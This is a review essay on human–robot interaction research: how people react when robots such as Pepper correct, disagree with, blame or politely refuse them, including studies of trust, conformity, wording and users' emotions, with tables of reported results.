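A robot might do better if the experimenter gave it some authority. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people were more likely to trust Pepper when it assisted a human authority than when it was in charge. In the Manchester game, the experimenter could have said, "Pepper will keep an eye on the boxes while you're out." If the refusals came from loyalty to the experimenter, that should have reduced them considerably.

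Pepper also didn't say how the ball had moved, and several participants wanted a fuller explanation. One suggested that Pepper say it had seen the experimenter swap two balls during the questionnaire. This would give participants a reason to doubt their memory of the boxes and explain how Pepper knew something they didn't.

People will sometimes follow a robot that can see what they can't. In the game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players could start by taking a visible brick of the highest value or one that was hidden from them. When the robot pointed to the hidden brick, they chose it about 30% of the time. They may have trusted the robot or only wanted to be kind to it. Unlike in Manchester, taking the robot's advice didn't require them to admit a mistake.

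The Manchester participants had no way to check the robot's claim without spoiling the experiment. One person opened the boxes early, and the researchers excluded that person's data. The 16% is therefore the rate at which people took a robot's word without checking. A cook can check by tasting the salt, so a warning in a kitchen could be useful even if the cook doesn't believe it, as long as it prompts them to check.

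### A robot that disagrees about the desert

People responded better to the robot in *I'm Sorry, Dave* (Takayama, Groom and Nass, 2009). Forty people chose items for surviving in a desert and discussed their choices with a robot that either always agreed or sometimes disagreed. The robot gave the same reasons in both cases and changed only its verdict. As a made-up example, it might say that a mirror can signal to aircraft and a knife can cut cloth for shade, then either endorse the person's choice of the knife or recommend the mirror.

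Participants could then change their minds. Out of three choices, they changed an average of 0.95 when the robot disagreed and 0.20 when it agreed. Because everyone heard the same facts, the extra changes must have come from the disagreement. People felt more similar to the robot that always agreed, but they did not like the disagreeing robot any less overall. However, with about 20 people in each group, the study could have reliably detected only a very large drop in liking.

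Takayama and colleagues also had the robot's voice come from its body for half of the participants and from a separate control box for the rest. People liked the disagreeing robot better when its voice came from the box, and the agreeing robot better when the voice came from its body.

At least three explanations are possible. Takayama and colleagues designed the box as a form of politeness, in which physical distance softens disagreement much as distant wording does. People may instead have blamed the disagreement on the box, or on whoever had programmed it, rather than on the robot. A robot whose voice comes from somewhere else may also seem less like a social being, so people would care less about its opinion of them.

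The preference for the robot's own voice when it agreed fits the second and third explanations well, because agreement would also count for less if it seemed to come from elsewhere or from a mere device. Politeness explains the preference less easily, unless distance makes agreement seem cold. Asking participants whether the robot or the box had disagreed with them would help to separate these explanations. The effect also needs to be replicated, since there were only about ten people for each combination of voice and verdict.

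### Being sure and being persuaded

An average of 0.95 changes out of three is about 32%, twice the acceptance rate in Manchester. An obvious explanation is that choosing desert equipment is a matter of judgement, whereas the Manchester participants had seen the balls go into the boxes.

Two research teams repeated the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments with robots in place of human actors, and neither found that people went along with the robots' wrong answers, according to *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018). In Asch's experiments, participants had to match the length of a line. They were right 99% of the time when alone, but when a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it 37% of the time.

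Salomons and colleagues then tried a question without an obvious answer. Working alongside three small robots, thirty people chose which of six whimsical drawings best matched a word. When all three robots picked the same drawing and it differed from the participant's, participants who could see the robots' first choices switched to that drawing 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who couldn't see them.

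Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, found that people accepted a robot's correction more often on matters of fact than on matters of judgement. The explanation therefore can't simply be that people accept correction on judgement and refuse it on fact. In the study, 56 participants answered questions with iCub, a child-sized humanoid that a hidden operator controlled. Some questions asked for difficult comparisons of weight, sound or colour, and others concerned everyday life, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops matter more at the pool. When iCub disagreed, participants switched to its answer 32% of the time on average for the sensory comparisons and 20% for the everyday questions.

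The participants' comments help to explain this. Several preferred to rely on iCub's perception because they thought it was better than their own, although a musician trusted her own ear for the sounds. On everyday matters, one participant pointed out that the robot had never been to a swimming pool, and some tried to teach it that public pools in Paris require a cap. The robot in the desert study presumably had no first-hand experience of its topic either, but it gave reasons, whereas iCub only named the other item on the everyday questions.

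A simple calculation can represent the balance between a person's certainty and a robot's reliability. Let *b* be how likely people think they are to be right before the robot speaks, and *r* how likely they think the robot is to be right. Assume that there are only two possible answers and that the two parties make mistakes independently. After a disagreement:

Odds that the person is right = b / (1 − b) × (1 − r) / r

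On this account, a person should accept the correction whenever *r* is greater than *b*. Suppose people think the robot is right 90% of the time. Someone who saw the ball go into the box might be 98% sure it is there. The robot's disagreement divides their odds of being right by 9, from 49 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, so they should still be 84% sure and refuse the correction. Someone who is 60% sure about the knife should be only 14% sure after the same robot disagrees, and should switch to the mirror. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same robot could persuade most people about the desert and almost nobody about the ball.

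The calculation doesn't cover what happens if the conversation continues. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a Furhat robot. After each student had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot defended a wrong one. Fourteen of the 22 students accepted the robot's solution, three of them immediately and eleven after a debate.

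| What the person and robot disagreed about | How often people moved to the robot's answer |
|---|---|
| Where a ball was (Hellou and colleagues) | 16% of people |
| Which item matters more in everyday life (Gaudiello and colleagues) | 20% of disagreements |
| Which drawing suits a word (Salomons and colleagues) | 29% of rounds |
| Weights, sounds and colours (Gaudiello and colleagues) | 32% of disagreements |
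| What to take into a desert (Takayama and colleagues) | 32% of choices |
| A geometry problem (González-Oliveras and colleagues) | 14% of people at once, 64% after debate |

The immediate rate in the geometry study is close to the rate in Manchester, where participants heard a correction and then had to decide. This suggests Pepper might have persuaded many more people if it had argued longer. The comparison is rough because students may expect a robot in a lesson to know more than they do. It is also uncomfortable because the robot in the geometry study was wrong. Most people also sided with the robot in the medication scenario that Wang and colleagues tested, but there it contradicted someone else's memory.

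High acceptance is therefore a sign of a good correction only if the robot is right. A better measure would be how much more often people accept true corrections than false ones, but the studies in the table don't provide it. Hellou and colleagues' robot was always right, and the robot in the geometry problem was always wrong.

### When disagreement costs trust

The Manchester and desert studies found no overall loss of regard, but both could easily have missed one. A larger study, *When the Robot Says “No”*, did find a loss. Its 241 participants gave Pepper their opinions on either a human or a technical topic, and the robot agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Those it disagreed with trusted it less, thought it less expert and were less willing to share personal data than those in the other two groups. The topic made no difference to these effects.

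The study's measures of compliance included sharing data and donating money. Neither is the same as accepting what the robot said, because someone could find Pepper's argument convincing and still decline to share their phone number.

These participants had also given opinions, which nobody could check, so they had little reason to conclude that Pepper knew more than they did. A cook who tastes the food after a warning about salt finds out that the robot was right, which might make up for the annoying interruption. The loss of trust in this study is therefore better evidence about a robot that objects to the cook's menu than about one that warns about the salt.

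Neutral replies did as well as agreement on every measure, which suggests that a robot can be honest without being unpopular. It could stay out of arguments about taste without flattering anyone. However, some participants may have taken neutrality for mild approval, as people did when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral chatbot replies.

### When the robot blames the user

People respond worst when a robot blames them for a failure. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), people taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, itself or the team. Participants had "a powerful and consistent negative response" to the robot when it blamed them, and they liked it more when it blamed itself than when it blamed the team.

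Since that robot had performed badly, participants may have thought the blame was unfair. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) tested whether the fairness of the blame matters. Sixty students each played a game with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. The student and Pepper took turns counting the objects in ten pictures, supposedly in competition with other human-robot teams. The screen always ranked their team sixth and showed either the student or Pepper with the lower score.

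Pepper then said either "I think you are doing a bad job" or "I think I am doing a bad job." The scores on the screen supported the remark for half of the students in each group and contradicted it for the other half. In a second round, the student and Pepper judged whether black or white covered more of a picture. Pepper disagreed with the student on four of five pictures, and van der Hoorn and colleagues counted how often the student gave way.

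| Measure | Result when Pepper blamed the student instead of itself | Variation explained by whom it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Lower | 26% |
| Social trust | Lower | 14% |
| Willingness to work with it again | Lower | 11% |
| Giving way to its answers | No significant difference (p = 0.068) | 6% |
| Trust in its performance | No significant difference (p = 0.135) | 4% |

Students could apparently resent the robot and still think it was good at counting. Several said afterwards that they believed it had a sensor for the task. Students gave way to the robot somewhat less often after it blamed them, but the difference could easily be chance. Some also said they tried to balance their own answers with the robot's, so how often they gave way reflects fairness as well as trust.

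Whether the blame was accurate had no significant effect on any of these five measures. Almost all of the blamed students reacted indignantly, including those whose scores were lower than Pepper's. If this holds more widely, people won't necessarily forgive a robot for blaming them just because it was right. There was a hint (p = 0.056) that Pepper seemed friendliest when it falsely blamed itself, a white lie that the scores on the screen immediately exposed.

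An ordinary correction probably does less harm than these results suggest. Unlike "You are doing a bad job", "That is salt" tells the person which container to avoid and doesn't criticise their ability. As van der Hoorn and colleagues acknowledge, the blame couldn't help anyone improve their score. They also had no group in which Pepper blamed nobody, so part of the gap may exist because people were charmed when the robot criticised itself, which made a few students say "awww".

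### Letting people find out who was right

Most of these experiments end before participants can learn whether the robot's corrections are reliable. A household robot will correct the same person many times, and that person will often find out later whether it was right. Salomons and colleagues came closest to studying this, because a game master announced the correct drawing after each of the 20 rounds. Participants at first followed the robots about as often as Asch's participants had followed the actors, but many stopped once the robots had chosen wrongly. However, the robots' first choice was right in only half of the rounds where all three opposed the participant, so participants had no chance to learn that the robots were reliable.

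The Manchester game could easily be extended to ten rounds, with participants leaving the room before each one and opening the boxes at the end. Pepper would correct all of the participants' false beliefs in one group and go along with all of them in another. After each round, the researchers would record whether people accepted the correction and, separately, how much they trusted and liked the robot.

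Opening the boxes would show people how often they are wrong, as well as how often Pepper is right. In the earlier calculation, a person who is 98% sure where the ball is should give way only to a robot they think is right more than 98% of the time, and it would take a very long game to establish that. But if the balls turn out to have moved during half of the person's absences, *b* falls to 0.5. The person should then accept a correction from a robot they think is right 90% of the time, even if their opinion of the robot hasn't changed. The group whose robot never corrects them would also see that the balls had moved, so comparing trust in the two groups would show how much trust Pepper gains by correcting people.

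The results could also help distinguish between the explanations for the 42 refusals. If people refused because they trusted the experimenter, acceptance should jump as soon as they open a box and find the wrong ball. If they simply dislike being corrected by a machine, acceptance should stay low even after Pepper has been right several times. If acceptance rises while liking falls, people will have learned to depend on a robot they would rather not have around, which would give designers good reason to change how it speaks.

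## Does softer wording help, or does it weaken the message?

Softer wording is the easiest remedy for a robot that people believe but resent, since it requires no new sensors. If the robot tells a cook "I think that may be salt" instead of "That is salt," the cook may well like the robot better but may also take the warning less seriously.

The earlier calculation of when a person should give way to a robot shows how this could happen. Suppose a cook is 80% sure that the container holds sugar and thinks the robot is right 95% of the time. After "That is salt", the cook should be only 17% sure that it is sugar, and should put the container down. But suppose the "I think" and the "may" lead the cook to treat the warning as only 75% reliable. The cook should then still be 57% sure that it is sugar, and should pour. "Sorry to interrupt, but that is salt" avoids this risk because it softens the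 interruption without expressing doubt about the salt.

Researchers have used words such as "polite" and "indirect" to describe apologies, hedges, praise, jokes and hints. Some of their findings conflict only because they tested different kinds of softening, so each robot's exact wording matters.

### Watching advice and receiving it

*How a Robot Should Give Advice* (Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler, 2013) provides the best-known evidence for soft wording. People watched videos in which a human or robot helper advised someone who was baking. The helpers used hedges, discourse markers (informal words such as "well" or "you know"), both, or neither. Either kind of softening made both human and robot helpers seem more considerate, more likeable and less controlling, but combining the two added nothing. A robot that already sounds friendly therefore has little to gain from hedges, which may make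 its advice less clear.

The people rating these helpers weren't doing the baking themselves. Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014), in *Let Me Tell You!*, tested whether people who receive the advice react the same way. They divided 45 students and staff at Tufts University into three groups of 15. One group watched videos of robots teaching an actor to draw simple things such as a tulip or a koala. Another did the drawings while robots instructed them remotely, and the third did them with the robot in the room. A hidden operator triggered each scripted instruction when the person was ready for it.

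Everyone received both direct and indirect instructions. For the koala's nose, the direct robot told people to sketch a vertical oval and added, "This is the nose." The indirect robot began, "Great! Now, to add a nose, let's sketch", and then described the same oval. The indirect version added praise, a purpose and a friendly "let's" without leaving anything out.

Across the three groups, people liked the robot more and found it less controlling when it spoke indirectly, but only those watching the videos also found it more considerate. Twelve of the 15 video viewers preferred the indirect style, while nine of the 15 people in each of the other two groups preferred the direct one.

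If everyone chose one style or the other, a gap this large between viewers and participants would arise by chance in only about one in 70 such experiments. It is less clear that participants prefer directness, because 18 out of 30 is close to an even split. They may not have cared much either way. A person who is drawing wants to know what to draw next, and may also notice that the robot says "Great!" whatever the drawing looks like.

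Strait and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume findings from onlookers apply to people who deal with a robot directly. That warning is fair for considerateness and preference, but it applies less to liking and perceived control, where they reported no such difference between the groups. The softer style therefore kept some of its advantage even with people who were busy drawing.

Wording was only one influence on how people saw the robots. The more mechanical of the two robots seemed less considerate and less likeable with a female voice than with a male one. Ten of the 15 people who shared a room with the robots preferred the mechanical one to the human-like one, which participants found eerier. In the desert study, people liked a disagreeing robot better when its voice came from a separate box.

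In both the baking videos and the drawing lessons, the robots helped beginners but didn't correct them. Beginners expect instructions and lose little face by receiving them. A cook who has just reached for the wrong container has more face to lose, so softer wording could matter more to them. Strait and colleagues timed the drawings, but they didn't report whether people drew faster or more accurately with either style.

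### Politeness by rule

Some researchers doubt that robots should copy human politeness. For *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students. They first asked about politeness in general, which all the participants took to mean politeness between people. Then they revealed a Furhat robot and asked how the participants expected it to behave.

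Participants described two kinds of politeness between people. One adapts to the individual, for example by listening closely, speaking indirectly or telling a white lie. The other follows social rules, such as saying "please" and "thank you" or using the formal German *Sie* instead of *du*. They mostly expected the second kind from the robot. Fourteen expected it to focus on being informative and neutral. Eight expected it to always be equally polite, since a robot doesn't get hungry or have a bad day.

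Nearly all of them also thought that somebody other than the robot had decided its manners. One doubted that a robot could be polite at all and attributed any politeness to its programmers. If many users think this way, some softeners will suit a robot better than others. "Sorry to interrupt" is a convention, so it can work even if the cook doesn't believe the robot is sorry, but "I love what you're doing with that batter" works only if the cook thinks the robot can love something.

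Participants didn't necessarily expect a robot that was polite by rule to be honest too. Six expected it to be somewhat dishonest when the truth would hurt the user, and one of them reasoned that people don't really like honesty. Another participant would have been surprised if programmers had made a commercial product dishonest. Expectations also depended on where the robot was. Nine people expected to be able to adjust its manners at home, and one thought it would start out extremely polite and then learn to talk the way its user did. Another saw no need for special politeness from a robot they had bought to do a job.

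People's expectations of a robot may differ from their preferences. These expectations may also be out of date, because the interviews took place in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. One participant couldn't yet imagine having a deep conversation with a robot but thought it might be possible within a few years. People who now talk to chatbots regularly may expect a robot to adapt to them much more.

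### Four ways to refuse a colleague

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested specific wordings. Thirty-one people from a university community in Colorado each played Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a Furhat robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes improper requests of the robot, asking it for the code Sam needs to collect payment, asking it to take five minutes off the team's recorded time, inviting it to agree that Sam is unqualified, and suggesting that, as a joke, it pretend not to recognise Sam.

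The robot had four responses, one for each of Brown and Levinson's ways of performing a face-threatening act. Every participant heard all 16 combinations of request and response. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four videos of about ten seconds. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is best, with the in-person result first.

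| Type of response | What the robot said | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.32, 5.17 | 5.11, 5.76 |
| Negative politeness | An apology, then a reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.00, 5.13 | 5.85, 6.14 |
| Positive politeness | "Hey friend", then "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.12, 4.63 | 4.62, 5.24 |
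| Hint | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.65, 4.05 | 4.62, 5.14 |

The apologetic refusal did about as well as the bald one on effectiveness and better on appropriateness. People also thought it was the most polite of the four. So softening didn't weaken the message here, presumably because Riley could still tell that the answer was no.

The hint weakened the message. One participant in the online study wondered how a team member was "supposed to know whether that's a yes or no". Only five of the 200 participants commented on the wording, because the question asked what else they would like to know about the situation, but their remarks fit the ratings. People in both studies also rated the hint harsher than the apology. Mott and colleagues suspect that it came across as passive-aggressive because the robot's voice and face couldn't convey a light-hearted tone.

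Both teams recommend a policy they call bounded proportionality, in which the robot is harsher about worse requests but uses only clear, formal responses. It would refuse bluntly when a request involved cheating or could cost somebody money, and apologetically when the request was unkind or merely silly.

The ratings support the limit on wording better than they support varying the harshness. In the in-person study, the bald response seemed to suit serious requests better than less serious ones. It was rated about as appropriate as the apologetic response for the payment code (5.77 and 5.87), but much less appropriate for the insult to Sam (4.45 and 5.68). The larger online study did not find good evidence of this pattern. If the apologetic refusal is at least as good for every request, a robot could always use it without judging how bad the request is.

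In both studies, people rated the apologetic refusal as the most appropriate, even though they said it was more polite than the request deserved and that the bald refusal came closest to matching the request. Apparently people don't mind if a robot is more courteous than it has to be.

### Would it sound better from a person?

Mott and colleagues take their results to mean that people don't expect robots to mimic human ways of speaking. They suggest that a robot may lack the standing to address its teammates familiarly, and that "friend" may sound insincere coming from a machine. Formal language might also be more honest, because it doesn't imply that the robot has feelings or belongs to the group.

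These explanations are plausible, but neither experiment had a human colleague say the same four lines. "Aren't you trying to get us written up today?" might annoy people whoever said it. Pinker, summarizing research on conversation between people, also ranks hints well below deference for politeness, so the low ratings for hints may have little to do with robots. Torrey and colleagues did compare human and robot helpers, and informal softening improved impressions of both.

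The "Hey friend" response was sarcastic, so it is also a poor test of friendliness in general. The drawing robot's "Great!" and "let's" are positive politeness too, and people liked the robot more when it used them. A kitchen robot could say "Let's take the other container, that one is salt" without claiming to be the cook's friend.

Many people in the online study were more concerned about the robot's power than its wording. About 20 asked about the data it collected or who would see it, and one asked whether it would report bad behaviour or tell Sam. Sixteen asked whether it had authority over the people it worked with. Another participant thought a politer response made more sense for a first offence. Similar concerns could arise at home, where a cook may resent even a gentle remark about the salt if the robot repeats the story at dinner.

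### Matching the response to the request

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested whether the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet contained money.

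Pepper either asked whether the student was sure they should ask for this, or rebuked them: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Everyone saw all four combinations and rated the harshness of each response from 0 to 100, where 50 was just right.

| Request | Pepper asked a question | Pepper gave a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh |
| A look in the wallet | Perhaps not harsh enough | About right |

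The evidence is much stronger for Pepper's rebuke of the student for wanting a hint (a Bayes factor of nearly 89,000) than for the other three conditions (all below 3). That rebuke was also the only response that clearly made people like Pepper less. Because the gentle question about the wallet did not have this effect, Jackson and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of gentleness.

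That advice makes sense for keeping the robot likeable, but it makes less sense for stopping somebody from going through a wallet, because the experiment didn't show whether the student gave up the idea. People also thought the gentle question was too polite for that request, rating Pepper's politeness at about 67 when 50 was ideal.

Viewers of the Battleship videos could compare the question only with a moral rebuke, which may explain why it did well with the minor request even though hints received poor ratings in the later studies. A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't give hints during a game" would have been both clear and polite, and might have done better than either. When Mott and colleagues included a refusal of that kind, people considered it the most appropriate response even to the harmless prank.

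Viewers also rated Pepper as both too polite and too direct after the introductory video, before it had refused anything. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of directness may be flawed. But the ratings make sense if people don't see politeness and directness as opposites, in which case a robot can be both polite and direct.

### A refusal is not a correction

Results about refusing immoral commands may not apply to correcting factual mistakes. A student who asks Pepper to look in a wallet already knows whose wallet it is, so "Are you sure?" can work by prompting the student to think again. The cook doesn't know that the container holds salt, and so can honestly answer yes to "Are you sure you want to add that?"

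A robot that refuses a request also controls what happens next, so it still doesn't hand over Sam's payment code if Riley misses the hint. A robot that corrects a cook lacks that control, and if the cook misses the hint, the salt goes into the cake. Vague wording is therefore riskier in a correction than in a refusal, even though the subject is less serious.

Harshness is also harder to justify, because the cook hasn't done anything wrong. The robot can still match its response to the situation, but the urgency of its warning should depend on the harm it would prevent, not on anyone's guilt. "Stop, that's bleach" is forceful without blaming anybody. When there is more time, "Sorry, that one is salt" is gentler and just as clear.

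### When the polite robot gets it wrong

A robot's politeness may matter less than whether it does its job correctly. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, which reports experiments with a robot arm and a mobile robot. The 59 participants were young adults with engineering backgrounds. The polite robots followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff, which *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* lists as don't impose, give options and be friendly. The strict robots followed none of the rules but weren't rude. Each kind either did its job correctly or made deliberate mistakes.

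People gave the highest ratings to robots that were polite and correct. But in both experiments, they rated the strict robot that worked correctly above the polite one that made mistakes. When the robots made no mistakes, politeness improved ratings of the mobile robot but not of the arm. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* suggests that the strict arm's ratings were already too high to improve much.

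An earlier and smaller version of the experiment appears in a doctoral proposal, Kumar (2021), in *Understandable Robots*. Nineteen engineering students arranged coloured cubes that a robot arm brought them, and rated their experience from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Correct robot | Erring robot | Polite robot | Strict robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.11 | 2.26 | 3.13 | 3.24 |
| Satisfaction | 4.28 | 2.09 | 3.11 | 3.26 |
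| Trust | 4.70 | 1.92 | 3.17 | 3.45 |

Mistakes lowered every rating by about two points or more, while politeness made no significant difference. Even so, when students chose the best of the four versions, ten picked the polite robot that worked correctly and seven picked its strict counterpart. Thirteen said the polite robot that made mistakes was the worst.

Kumar suggests that people may find a robot's mistakes more frustrating when it is polite, but the experiment allows another explanation. The polite arm greeted the students and let them choose each cube's colour by pressing a button, while the strict arm brought the cubes in its own order. When the polite arm made a mistake, it presumably ignored a choice it had just invited the student to make. That could be more irritating than getting cubes in the wrong order, even if nobody minded the greeting.

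The students' indifference to politeness also fits what happened in the drawing lessons. In an earlier study by the same group, engineering students of similar age preferred the polite robot, but they had a passive role. Kumar thinks the students arranging cubes may have been too focused on the task to pay attention to the robot's manners.

These experiments varied the robot's mistakes, not the user's, so they can't show how politely a robot should correct someone. They do suggest that apologising for the interruption won't make up for the error when a robot wrongly insists the sugar is salt. Engineering students moving cubes may also care more about performance than most people would at home, and an arm bringing them a blue cube didn't threaten their self-image.

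### Liking the wording and acting on it

Several of these findings fit together if the value of soft wording depends on what the listener is trying to do. A viewer judging the robot's manners has time to notice a friendly phrase, while someone drawing a koala or arranging cubes mostly needs the robot to be clear and correct. But being in the room doesn't explain everything, because the four refusals ranked in much the same order in person and on video. The people who played Riley spoke to a real robot, but they were reading somebody else's requests from a laptop and had no use for Sam's code.

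None of the participants in these studies had made a mistake of their own for the robot to correct, and people who have could respond better or worse to softer wording. A cook hurrying to finish a cake may want the shortest possible warning, but one who feels foolish may be grateful to hear "those containers look alike". The results can't show which reaction is more common.

How much a robot softens a correction should also depend on the harm that could follow if the user misses the point. Missing an overly soft remark about the shape of a biscuit leaves the cook with slightly uneven biscuits, while missing an equally soft allergen warning may put a guest in hospital. The utility model of polite speech can represent this by giving more weight to being informative as the possible harm increases, but people rating a robot's likeability after a short video have no reason to consider that harm.

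Nearly all of the measures in these studies are people's opinions of the robot. Even the effectiveness ratings for the four refusals are guesses about whether a response would work. There is less evidence about what people do, and it is less favourable to soft wording. In the Swedish classroom experiment, students gave way to the robot less often when it seemed unsure. Kumar also cites an exercise study by Rea and Schneider (2021), in which people performed better with a robot that made face-threatening remarks than with a polite one. This shows that people can respond well to impolite wording, although working harder at exercise isn't the same as accepting a correction.

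Being liked still matters if it keeps people using the robot. Suppose cooks understand a plain correction 98% of the time and a hint 70% of the time. If the plain robot annoys them into turning it off for a fifth of their baking, they will understand its corrections for about 78% of their mistakes. The hinting robot can reach at most 70%, even if nobody turns it off. A robot that says "Sorry, but that is salt" might be as clear as the plain one and stay on for 90% of the baking, which would raise the figure to 88%. These numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured how often people understood a robot's correction or how long they would keep the robot on.

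## How do angry, sad or embarrassed people respond to correction?

Participants in studies comparing polite and blunt robots were mostly calm, but people using a robot at home may not be. Suppose a cook reaches for the salt by mistake and the robot says, "That is salt." The correction could make a cook who has just shouted at a landlord angrier, barely register with one grieving a parent, and feel like a second humiliation to one who has just dropped the eggs in front of guests.

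### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated the person is, from calm to agitated. Anger and sadness are equally unpleasant, but anger is usually high in arousal and sadness is usually low. Delight can be as high in arousal as anger. Embarrassment is unpleasant and tends to come with a short burst of arousal.

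The two scales don't capture what a feeling is about, which matters for correction. Angry people usually blame somebody, and that may be the robot if it is nearby. Embarrassment concerns how a person looks to others, so it is already a loss of face, and a correction can add to it directly. Sadness is often about a loss that has nothing to do with the robot, and a sad cook may not have the energy to argue. An experiment that grouped all three as "upset users" could average out opposite effects and find no overall effect.

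Researchers often measure arousal with electrodes on the palm, which register how well the skin conducts electricity. Conductance increases as the sweat glands become active. Researchers usually report its average level over some period and the number of small, sudden rises. Excitement increases both as readily as distress does, so skin conductance gives some information about arousal but little about valence.

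Heart rate is harder to interpret. *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction* (Weidemann and Rußwinkel, 2021) cites studies in which it rose with frustration, while *The Critical Robot* (Marx, Könczöl and colleagues, 2024) cites others in which negative feedback slowed it. People can report the feeling itself in questionnaires, but they may not recognise what they feel or may prefer not to admit it. Weidemann and Rußwinkel combine several methods because none is reliable enough alone.

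### Resisting the robot or giving in to it

Arousal could plausibly affect how someone responds to a correction in two opposite ways. It may narrow attention to whatever upset the person and make them defensive, so an angry cook notices that the robot has interrupted but misses the word "salt". Or it may use up the attention people need to examine what they hear, so they do as they are told.

Experimenters can easily mistake unquestioning acceptance for a good response to correction. As an invented example, suppose a calm cook accepts 80% of true corrections and 30% of false ones, a defensive cook accepts 50% and 10%, and an unquestioning cook accepts 95% and 80%. If the robot in the experiment is always right, the unquestioning cook will seem to respond best.

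Angry people complied more with a robot in an experiment by Dong and Jeon (2025), reported in *Happiness improves perceptions and game performance in an escape room*. Forty-six college students worked with a Pepper robot to solve puzzles and get out of an escape room. According to the Virginia Tech dissertation *Effects of Human Emotions, Robot Reliability, and Team Hierarchy on Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), each student first spent 12 minutes writing about an experience that had made them either angry or happy.

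Angry students followed the robot's instructions significantly more than happy students did, but fewer of them escaped. Happy students found the robot more likeable, safer and more comfortable to be with. Among the students who failed to escape, the angry ones had more cognitive trust in the robot, which is similar to performance trust.

The angry students seem to have obeyed without thinking, but there are other possible explanations. They may have complied more because they were doing badly on the puzzle and had more reason to accept help. There was also no group in a neutral mood, so it's possible that anger didn't increase compliance at all and happiness reduced it by making people keener to try their own ideas. Since happiness can be as arousing as anger, the difference may have little to do with arousal.

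The dissertation also describes two follow-up experiments. In one, with 86 people, participants complied more with a reliable robot than with an unreliable one, and happy participants trusted the robot more than angry ones did. In the other, with 52 people, participants complied more when the robot was in charge, and happy participants talked to it more. Compliance depended mainly on the robot's reliability and on who was in charge, while emotion mostly affected how people saw the robot and how much they spoke to it.

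Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, also changed people's emotions, but found no significant link between those emotions and how much people trusted or relied on an automated aid. People's stable tendency to trust predicted their initial trust much better than their emotions did. On this evidence, the idea that anger makes people obey a machine is only a hypothesis worth testing. If it is true, a robot should check its facts more carefully before correcting an angry user, who would be less likely to catch its mistakes.

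The anger in the escape room came from a memory, but in Weidemann and Rußwinkel's experiment the robots caused the frustration. Thirty people handed coloured balls to Pepper and to a robot arm, which were supposed to drop each ball into the right basket. The robots made errors on nine of eleven balls for one group and on two for the other. Frustration lowered people's sense of being in control. In politeness terms, their negative face was already damaged, so they would have more reason than usual to resent a robot that interrupts to tell them what to do.

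A correction can also cause frustration or anger. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching software that responds to emotion, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues list feedback from the software among the things that make learners frustrated or angry. A robot that waits until a user is calm may still upset them by correcting them.

### Criticism from a robot and from a person

Marx and colleagues compared how people's bodies react to criticism from a robot and from a human. Seventy-two people, most of them students, watched a sequence of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one three steps earlier. A human experimenter or the robot Pepper, controlled by a hidden operator, ran each session. Partway through, the experimenter or robot told each participant that they had done either better than 87% of people or worse than 81%. This feedback was random. The researchers chose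 the letter task because people find it hard to judge how well they are doing on it.

The table shows how participants' bodies responded in the 20 seconds after the feedback, as a change from when they were resting.

| Measure | Praise from robot | Criticism from robot | Praise from person | Criticism from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | 0.32 | 2.84 | 4.60 | 3.15 |
| Frequency of sudden rises | −9.35 | −8.06 | −4.00 | −4.82 |
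| Heart rate | −0.68 | −1.49 | 1.70 | 4.41 |

Skin conductance rose much more after praise from a person than after praise from the robot, but about equally after criticism from either. Marx and colleagues suggest that people learn from criticism that they have fallen short, whoever delivers it, while praise also conveys approval, which matters more coming from a person. The factor *a*, which represents how much a robot's opinion counts, would then be close to 1 for blame and close to 0 for praise. Users would feel a robot's correction but hardly notice a compliment meant to soften it.

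But the other two measures don't fit this pattern. After criticism, heart rate was about six beats a minute lower with the robot than with the person, and sudden rises in skin conductance were less frequent. Both differences are around one standard deviation. So only one of the three measures supports the finding that a robot's criticism is as arousing as a person's, and with about 18 people in each group, that measure could have missed a moderate difference.

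Participants' confidence in their performance barely changed after criticism, going from 3.88 to 3.86 on a five-point scale when the robot criticised them and from 3.77 to 3.92 when the person did. Marx and colleagues think people protect themselves by taking credit for good results and questioning the validity of bad ones. Doubt was justified in this experiment, because the feedback was made up and participants had answered about 80% of the items correctly, but people could dismiss accurate criticism in the same way.

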